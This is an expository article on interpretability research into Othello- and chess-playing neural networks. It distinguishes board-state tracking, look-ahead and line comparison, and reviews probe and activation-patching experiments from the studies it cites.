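# State tracking and look-ahead as separate claims about game-playing networks

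## What are the three claims, and how can they be tested?

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by what happens inside the network. Board games suit this work because their rules are exact, so a short program can compute the correct position after any list of moves, and a strong engine can supply the best continuation. Since 2022, research groups have studied the internals of networks that play Othello and chess. In some experiments they looked for the current position inside the network, in others for future moves, and in a few for signs that the network compares one course of play with another. People who argue about AI often cite these different findings together, as proof that networks "model the world" or "plan."

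*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses one chess puzzle as its running example, which helps to keep the three claims apart. Squares on a chessboard are named by column letter and row number. White's only winning move is knight to g6, where a black pawn can take it. Black has to take the knight, because it gives check and White's queen guards g8, the king's only escape square. The capture opens the column in front of the king, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate.

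Jenner and colleagues count each turn by one player as a move, which chess players call a ply. The knight move is therefore the first, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's mate is the third. A line is a sequence of moves by both players from a given position, and the principal variation is the line in which both sides play their best.

Suppose a network, shown this puzzle, picks the knight move. If its only input was the list of moves since the start of the game, it was not given the board, and it cannot reliably pick legal moves without some substitute for it. *State tracking* is the claim that the network works out the current position from the list, represents it internally and uses it. The position here means what stands on each square, whose turn it is, and any other facts the rules depend on, such as whether a player may still castle.

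*Look-ahead* is the claim that the network represents a specific future move or position, here the rook's arrival on h4, and that its present choice of the knight move depends on that representation. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner describes the idea as the model "representing which moves it's likely going to make a little bit into the future" and using that to decide now. Jenner says the team would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for something broader. Their definition covers both a network that starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares for it, and one that goes through its candidate moves and evaluates the follow-ups to each.

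Only the second procedure meets the definition of *line comparison*, which most people would call search. Here the network represents what follows from at least two candidate moves, say the knight move and a quiet rook retreat, and chooses between them by rating those outcomes. A network that followed only the knight line to its end would look ahead without comparing lines. Move scores count as line comparison only if they come from represented consequences, since every network that outputs move probabilities gives every legal move a score.

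### The claims in notation

The moves played so far are m₁, …, mₜ, the position they lead to is sₜ, and the move the network chooses there is aₜ. In the puzzle, aₜ is the knight move, aₜ₊₁ is the pawn's capture and aₜ₊₂ is the rook's mate. The network's activations, h, are the numbers it computes between input and output, and g is a simple function that extracts a fact from h. Each claim has two parts. The information must be *decodable*, meaning that some g can extract it from h, and *used*, meaning that changing it in h changes the output in the expected way.

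| Claim | Decodable | Used |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking | From m₁, …, mₜ alone, the network computes an h from which g recovers sₜ | Editing h until g reads a different position s′ shifts the output to moves that fit s′ |
| Look-ahead | g recovers aₜ₊₂, or the position after it, from h | Disturbing the part of h that carries aₜ₊₂ makes aₜ much less probable, and equal disturbances elsewhere do not |
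| Line comparison | For two candidates a and b, g recovers what follows each and how well it turns out | Spoiling the outcome of a inside h moves the choice to b, provided that b's outcome is still good |

Filan suggests an experiment of the last kind in the interview. It uses a puzzle with two routes to mate, one through a knight and one through a rook, and a network that picks the knight. The experimenter then intervenes to remove the later knight move from the network's calculations. If the network switches to the rook, its choice depends on both possible continuations in a structured way, which damage to the network alone would be unlikely to explain.

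The distinction between information that can be decoded from a system and information the system uses has a long history outside games. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces it through philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and sorts uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the lowest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that other parts of the system could use. Researchers usually test the format by checking whether a simple linear function can decode the information. At the top level, the system must act on the information. A rat's brain may carry readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, but this doesn't count as a representation at the top level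 if the rat finds its food without using it.

The lowest level is too weak to be of interest for board games. A list of moves determines the position, so the list and nearly anything computed from it carry all the information about the board. Decodability is worth testing because g must be simple. A complicated enough g could replay the game by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

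Philosophers have proposed a criterion for the "used" half that is much like the one in the table. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three conditions from Harding: the activations correlate with a property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The test for use is to remove the information by an intervention and see whether performance drops. The third condition matters in games too. If a researcher edits a network's activations to match a false board and the network then picks moves that would be legal on that board, it is hard to describe the result without saying that the activations stood for a board.

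### What the networks receive and what they learn to output

Othello is the simpler of the two games. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

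In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this game and called it Othello-GPT. A transformer takes in a sequence of items called tokens. In Othello-GPT, each token is one move, named by the square on which the disc lands. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The researchers trained the eight-layer network to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. They gave it no rules and no picture of a board, and nothing in its input states that C4 is next to B4.

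They trained it on two sets of games, about 140,000 from championship play and 20 million made up of random legal moves. Preferring good moves doesn't help a network trained on the random games, because the next move could be any legal one. Tracking the board helps it predict which moves are legal, but looking ahead doesn't, so the choice of training set affects what we should expect to find.

Chess transformers trained on game transcripts work the same way, and they came first. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts and judged from its predicted moves that it seemed to track the board. Their work inspired Li, Hopkins and colleagues to study Othello, which has a simpler board and simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

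Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search program. The search program tries out moves, runs the network on the resulting positions and collects the results in a tree. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and studied the network alone, and "Leela" below refers to that network. It chooses a move in one forward pass (the input goes through the layers once), without trying out moves on a board. It still plays well. A bot on the chess site Lichess that uses only the move-choosing part of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games.

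The input is the position itself. Twelve 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, mark where the pieces stand, and a few more encode facts such as castling rights. The standard network also receives the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy to work without these, so that they could alter a position without inventing the positions that led to it.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own set of activations at every layer. This lets researchers examine the activations on a move's squares before the move is played, such as those on h4 before a rook moves there. Two output heads share the main body of the network. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, which it scores using the final activations on only two squares, the one the piece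 leaves and the one it lands on. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Leela's training also gives a reason to suspect look-ahead. The network was trained to give immediately the answers that an earlier model had reached through many steps of tree search.

State tracking, on the other hand, is hardly a question for Leela, and a formal definition makes it clear why. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, split a network into a first part f₁, which turns the input into activations, and a second part f₂, which turns the activations into output. The world reaches the network through an observation function α, which in Othello amounts to writing down the moves. The activations contain a world model if some simple g satisfies

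φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where φ maps the world to a simplified picture of it, such as the colour of every square. One could satisfy this by accident, so they add conditions. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function reads the same picture straight from the input, and as *emergent* only if none reads it from the output. It is *causal* if its value predicts some varying aspect of what the network outputs.

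Leela does not meet the "learned" condition, because its input already contains the current position. Finding that position in its activations shows only that the layers have preserved it. Othello-GPT's input is a list of moves. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so a square is occupied exactly when it appears in that list or is one of the four centre squares, and a linear function of the input can tell occupied squares from empty ones. Othello-GPT would have to compute the colour of each disc, however, because a single move can flip discs several squares away.

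The same definition covers only the present state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the results of actions to future work, so a network can have a "world model" in their sense without any look-ahead. In reinforcement learning, a world model commonly also predicts the results of actions, and much of the confusion in this area comes from readers who assume that meaning.

### The tools

A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write its rule as

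hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁),

which means that layer n reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to what was there. Information that an early layer writes can thus survive to a late one. (Leela also rescales the vector as it goes, so the sum is not exact.) For researchers the stream works as a set of addresses: layer 10, square h4, 768 numbers. The address does not reveal what the numbers mean, and the vector on h4 need not be about h4, because the layers keep mixing information between squares.

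Each of Leela's 360 attention heads mixes information between squares by computing a weight for every pair, which sets how much one square's vector takes from the other's. This makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. The heads in Othello-GPT connect moves instead of squares, and each move can draw only on itself and earlier moves. A large weight shows that information could pass between two squares or moves, but not what information passes or whether the output would be worse without it.

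To find out what a network's activations represent, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from them. They run the network on many positions, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict, for example, whether a square holds a black disc, a white disc or no disc. Then they test it on positions that were not used in training. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix to score each option, and the option with the highest score is its prediction. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer between the activations and the scores, so it can detect information encoded in more complicated ways.

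A good probe score needs careful interpretation, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on part-of-speech tagging and a linear one 97.2%, but on the memorising task the nonlinear probe scored 92.8% and the linear one 71.2%. The nonlinear probe could therefore have learned most of its part-of-speech tagging itself.

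The most common control in the game studies is an untrained network with the same architecture and randomly initialised weights. Researchers train the same type of probe on its activations, which still carry some information about the input. Alain and Bengio (2016) noted in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that probes could extract useful information from the untrained layers of an image classifier. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an extreme case in a network that builds candidate drug molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy, so training had added almost nothing that the probe could read. Probe results should therefore be judged by the gap between the trained and untrained networks. Even a wide gap shows only that the information can be decoded, which is half of a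 claim.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a network can compute something and keep it in readable form without using it. The network learned to match brackets, and probes could read three facts from it: the nesting depth, the distance back to the matching bracket, and which bracket was open last. Erasing the directions that carried depth or distance barely affected the network's performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it.

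The opposite also happens. In a network that counts objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers that influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the general view that a failed probe shows only that the property is not *linearly* decodable at the chosen point.

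Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention, most commonly activation patching. Jenner and colleagues run the network on a puzzle and on a corrupted copy, with one pawn or piece added, removed or moved so that the winning move no longer wins. In the knight puzzle, a corruption might put a black piece where it guards h4. They then run the original again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run and let the remaining layers run normally. If the winning move becomes much less probable, the replaced activations held information that the network used and that differed between the two positions.

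Patching can also go the other way. van Duijn and colleagues describe the version in which one pastes a piece of the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the right answer comes back:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted).

A value near 1 means that the patched piece is enough to restore the answer. The two versions can disagree, for example when a network stores the same fact in two places. Overwriting one copy may then do no harm, while restoring one may bring the answer back. Both versions detect only what differs between the two inputs, so the result depends heavily on the choice of corrupted input. If the corrupted position is very different, nearly every activation changes, and the result isn't specific to look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore searched for small changes that disrupted Leela's choice but left the output of a much weaker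 chess network almost unchanged.

The damage is measured as the fall in a move's log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives the move. A fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%, or from 90% to about 67%. The scale is useful because equal proportional changes in the odds count equally, whatever the move's initial probability.

Ablation is a blunter test, in which researchers set the activations of one component, such as a whole head or a single attention weight, to zero and measure how the output changes. The component's activations may never be zero in normal use, so the network may fail for reasons that have little to do with the information being studied. To check for this, researchers usually ablate other components of similar or larger size and compare the results. Ablating a single direction may also have no effect because the information survives in other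 directions, where a newly trained probe could find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) sensibly warns in its full title that such an ablation does not test necessity.

One way to combine the methods is to edit the network along the direction that a probe has found. This can work, but the network may use a different direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that reads from a language model whether a statement is true. They split the activations into many separate features and switched off small groups of them. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Switching off features that mattered only to the probe flipped the answer in about 6% of cases and mostly disturbed the probe's reading.

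In the interview with Filan, Jenner describes a trade-off in the evidence for chess. A probe for future moves clearly concerns the future, but on its own it gives only a correlation. Interventions on squares and attention heads give causal evidence, but researchers then have to argue that the effects have anything to do with future moves. The two kinds of evidence are easier to combine for the current position in Othello. A researcher can adjust Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output shows a board with one disc flipped, work out from the rules which moves would be legal on that board, and check whether the network now predicts those moves.

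## Does Othello-GPT keep track of the board?

Before editing anything, Li and colleagues checked that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves. At every move of games it had not seen in training, they tested whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The network trained on 20 million random games put an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy with random weights. The network trained on championship play did so 5.17% of the time, but it had only about 112,000 games to learn from, and predicting championship moves depends on which moves are good as well as which are legal.

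The researchers also tested whether memorised games could explain such scores. Othello has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4). The researchers removed a quarter of the game tree by building a new training set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. A network trained on this set made illegal top predictions 0.02% of the time on test sequences it had never seen. Some boards in the test games can also arise after other openings, but this would not help the network recall a game, because it receives only moves.

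Playing legal moves is weak evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. The network might produce them using a long list of correlations between moves, without representing the board internally.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Each probe took as input the 512 numbers that the network computes for the latest move at a given layer. A probe that always outputs "empty" misclassifies about 47% of squares. The table gives the lowest error that each type of probe reached at any of the eight layers.

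| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network barely helped the linear probe, whose error never fell below 20%. The nonlinear probe's error fell from about 26% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one, so the gain must come from something Othello-GPT computes after training. In the network trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last layer, which feeds directly into the move scores.

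When Li and colleagues decoded the board with medium-sized probes, the results were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. This suggests that the network's representation of the board lags a little after a disc flips and loses some older information.

### Editing one disc

The next experiment tests whether the network uses this information. It has five steps:

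1. Run the network on part of a game, read the board B with the probe, and note which moves the network predicts.
2. Pick one square and define a target board B′, which is the same as B except for the disc on that square.
3. At the fourth layer, change the activations for the latest move until the probe reads B′.
4. Let the next layer run, edit the result in the same way, and carry on to the last layer.
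5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on B′.

The edit in the third step uses the formula

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here x is the vector of activations and p(x) is the set of probabilities the probe gives for the state of the square. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the target state a low probability. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting a small multiple α of it moves x towards the target. This is the usual method for training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The researchers repeat the step several times.

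Editing one layer is often not enough, because later layers also draw on the activations of earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. In one example, the layer after the edit changed the disc back to its old colour. Repeating the edit at later layers stopped this. The researchers got the best results by starting at the fourth layer, because earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably and starting too late leaves the network too little computation to change its predictions.

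Five edits in a row could overwrite the network's computation instead of revealing it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg respond to this concern in their later paper on world models, pointing out that an edit at a single layer also shifted the predictions in the right direction, though less strongly. They compare the activations to scratch paper: several layers write the board on it bit by bit, and several layers read from it, so an experimenter who wants to control the board may have to correct it in more than one place.

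To score the results, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, N, and took the network's N most probable moves. They counted as errors both the illegal moves among those N and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so every wrong move counts twice. Over 1,000 test cases with boards that can occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. The network's original predictions, scored against the edited boards, averaged 2.68 errors.

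A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, against 2.59 without it. No training game contained such a board, so the network cannot have learned a response to it as a special case. After the edit, the network nearly always predicted the moves that the rules of Othello allow on the new board. If the edit had changed only the probe's output, the predictions would have stayed the same or become scrambled. The result therefore meets the "used" half of the definition of state tracking almost exactly.

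Li and colleagues also repeated the edit square by square to see which discs a given prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that make the move legal, which are the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. If a move traps discs along two lines, flipping a disc in one of them has little effect because the other line still makes the move legal.

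### "Mine" and "yours"

It was still unclear why only a nonlinear probe could read the board if the network uses it so readily. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that the linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. They trained their probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

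A little algebra shows why this makes such a difference. For an occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let τ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = r × τ.

Suppose the network stores whether the disc on each occupied square belongs to the player to move (r), along with whose turn it is (τ). If both are coded as +1 or −1, the disc's colour (c) is their product. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of r and τ, so it cannot recover c, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The network can predict legal moves without c, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players and legality depends only on the values of r across the board.

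With the new labels, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh. With black and white as labels, a linear probe stayed at about 75% from the second layer on, and even the nonlinear probe peaked at 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network on random games and got nearly the same accuracies, 90.8% to 99.5% with the new labels and about 75% with the old.

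*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these scores with a floor, the accuracy available from knowing where players have placed discs, without working out any flips. The linear black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy is below this floor, so it isn't a partial success. The linear mine-and-yours probe covers 92% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, all of which is due to flips. This comparison is stricter than the one with an untrained network, and it provides the most direct evidence that Othello-GPT computes which discs have been flipped.

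The relabelling strengthens the argument that the network tracks the board, as well as raising the probe's score. Critics could say that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had assembled a board from scattered clues, but a linear probe is a single matrix multiplication and has much less room to do that. The result also shows that a probe can fail even when the network encodes the information. The first linear probes missed a simple code only because the researchers had labelled the board in human terms.

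It made the edits simpler too. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with one addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors against 2.73. The direction that the probe reads is therefore one that the network itself relies on, which, as the language-model experiments on truth probes showed, no one can take for granted.

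Because the board is encoded linearly, Nanda and colleagues could split the encoding into contributions from each part of the network and trace some of how it is built. The network first computes which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares into the activations for the latest move, and a probe can then tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move and others only to the opponent's, which fits a board sorted into "mine" and "yours". The network also has a direction for each disc that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one disc moved the predictions towards those for a board without the flip, with an average of 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit, though the other edits worked more cleanly.

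### Where the network doesn't use the board

Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by making a different kind of edit, one layer at a time. They ran the network on two possible next moves from the same position, then changed its activations after the second move so that the probe decoded the board that follows the first. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the first move. This happened in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though the probe is close to its most accurate there. By that stage the network has apparently stopped using the board and is computing its move predictions.

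Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large one. Editing the encoded board did not change the one-layer networks' choices in the expected way, and they conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it. But the test is somewhat unfair to a one-layer network, because an edit made after its only layer can affect only the final scoring step. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer one, so this kind of state tracking does not require a large network.

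Endgames are the more serious exception. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's top moves were all legal. From around move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and did so more often as the game went on. This wouldn't happen if the network always worked out the board and then the moves. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

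A shortcut would explain this. Late in the game few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict legal moves from which squares are empty and a little information about their surroundings. But it still uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs in the network's representation of positions after move 30, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both methods, perhaps producing a quick estimate in the early layers and then correcting it using the board.

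Its predictions do get worse at this stage. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is consistent with this because it counts only the cases where the network's top prediction is illegal.

### Other networks and other rules

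The results above all come from small networks of one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the two sets of games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language helped little and often made the results worse.

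The paper's best-known claim is that the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding." This score measures how closely two models' activations align, not how well either model locates discs on a board. Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models on Othello games and learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In the unsupervised version, they learned the map without information about which activations belong to the same moment in the same game. The score is the average cosine similarity after the mapping, where 100% would mean that the vectors point in exactly the same directions. In the published results for pairs of models, the unsupervised scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

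This calculation doesn't use the true board, so two networks could score highly because both encode the move number and the list of played squares. The networks had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and after that training their top moves in random games were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. The comparison shows that networks of different designs learn similar things from Othello games. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence considerably stronger than that of the earlier studies, but for state tracking it is weaker, because it involves neither a decoded board nor an edited one.

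A better replication, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants of Othello with different rules. In one, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, a move removes the trapped discs, so a square can become empty again and the list of played squares no longer shows which squares are occupied. Linear probes could still read "mine," "yours" and "empty" in every variant, and adding the probes' directions still steered the predictions.

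Chawla and colleagues trained some of their networks on two games at once. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own probe, so the network represents both boards in much the same way. They also tried a version of Othello with the usual rules but shuffled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03. After the best single rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way. The network had evidently learned the same structure under both sets of names, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only which square names tend to follow which.

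### Does a collection of local rules count as a board?

Othello-GPT has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel. It cannot apply one flipping rule to each move in turn, as a programmer would. As Nanda and colleagues note, replaying a game move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons found what look like many separate rules, each for a few particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron that other researchers had identified. If the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs." This is often right, because a move at A4 may have trapped the discs next to it. But the rule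 doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Some therefore object that Othello-GPT has no model of the board, only many rules of thumb that together usually give the right answer.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network such rules explain. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer (layer 5 in the paper, which counts from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule in the later layers describes a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

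When the researchers replaced the neurons with the predictions of their trees, the network still chose legal moves, but when they removed the neurons, its performance dropped sharply. In a finer test, they took two patterns that make the same square legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off only the neurons for one of them. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern and 0.76% of those with the other. This tenfold difference shows that the rules are specific, but 7.7% is low enough that they must be far from the whole mechanism, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their trees do not cover the circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

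All of this is consistent with state tracking, because the definition allows the network to work out the position with either one general rule or many narrow ones. In the editing experiments, changing the network's representation of a square from "mine" to "yours" changes which moves it predicts, regardless of how it arrived at "mine".

The objection would succeed if the rules went directly from the list of moves to the legal replies, without using a board. But the later rules are conditions on the state of squares, which suggests that they do use one. Singh and colleagues could have built this in by giving their trees the true board as input, but trees that used the network's own board, as read by probes, worked about as well. They also removed the probe's directions for each square at the sixth layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than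 chance, so the network has no second linear copy of the board at that layer for the rules to use. Something like a direct route from moves to replies appears only in the endgame, where it exists alongside the board.

So the local rules are best understood as describing how Othello-GPT tracks the board. Two recent philosophical accounts are consistent with this. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often have real internal models whose competence is spread over locally reliable fragments, and calls this "fractured understanding." Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish tracking the state of the world from grasping a compact principle behind it. Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board, but there is little evidence so far that it grasps such a principle.

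The objection is right that a board assembled in this way may not carry over to other uses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning networks on small new tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state. In the simplest version, every state gets a random label, 0 or 1. A network that tends to rely on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The Othello networks tended to rely on the set of legal next moves instead, so they often treated different boards with the same legal moves alike. This is a limit on what the network does with the board after further training, and it doesn't undo the evidence that the original network uses the board for its original task.

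The choice of training games makes a larger difference. Cao and colleagues recount an earlier study, also led by Vafa, in which the network trained on championship games failed to treat identical boards as the same state, predicting a move after one opening but rejecting it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Li and colleagues' probes were also less accurate on the championship network, with 9.4% of squares wrong at best, so the strong conclusion about state tracking applies only to the network trained on random games.

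## Do chess networks trained on move lists use the board they track?

Chess is a harder test of state tracking than Othello. Pieces leave squares and get captured, so a square that appears in the list of moves may later be empty. Some rules also depend on earlier moves as well as the current position. For example, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it returns to its starting square.

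Toshniwal and colleagues, whose work inspired the Othello studies, wrote each chess move as two tokens, the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This allows a simple test without a probe. The researcher gives the network a game followed by a single square, say e2, and checks whether the piece on e2 can reach the next square the network predicts. With enough training games, the transformer tracked pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy. With few games, it did much better if training also gave it some information about the board. Its accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced full attention to the game's history with an approximation, probably because missing one early move can put a piece on the wrong square for the rest of the game.

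These tests concern only the network's output. As with Othello, stronger evidence came from looking inside.

### Erasing a piece from the network's board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess. Earlier attempts to edit the board state represented inside an Othello network trained on human games had gone poorly. Karvonen suspected that the network had seen too few games, and the chess dataset was about 120 times larger. The input was standard move notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), with one character per token. This notation usually leaves out the square a piece moves from, so a network needs the knights' positions to interpret "Nf3".

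The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish, rated roughly 1300, they scored 46% and 64%. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games that Karvonen sampled still matched a game in the training set, so the networks were not simply repeating memorized games.

Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, with pieces labelled by whether they belonged to the player to move. The best probe was right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger, compared with about 75% for untrained copies. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger.

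To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the move list unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both the real board and one without the piece.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
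|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

An edit that merely discouraged the networks from moving the missing piece could account for much of the jump from about 41% to over 90%, because the unedited networks mostly fail by moving that piece. The column for the real board is more informative. After the edit, 90.4% of the smaller network's moves were legal without the piece, but only 81.8% were legal with it. At least 8.6% of its moves were therefore legal *only* if the piece was gone, such as a queen landing on the square where a pawn still stood. Without the edit, that share was at most 0.2%. The network was using the empty square, as the definition of state tracking requires.

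Karvonen also edited the smaller network one layer at a time. With no edit, 41.0% of its moves were legal on the board without the piece. Editing the first layer lowered that share to 7.7%, and editing the second lowered it to 23.0%. Edits to the middle layers raised it most, to a peak of 85.5% at the fifth layer, nearly as high as when Karvonen edited several layers together. Editing the last layer had almost no effect, at 42.5%. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello.

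Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as the players' skill. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger network, against 69.3% on an untrained copy. Karvonen derived a direction from the difference between strong and weak players' games and added it to the network's activations. This barely improved results in ordinary games, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the larger network's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The likely reason is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the network continues as a beginner would. The skill probe classed 99.4% of such games as weak play. A network can therefore play badly in strange positions without having lost track of the board.

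### Why a high rate of legal moves is not enough

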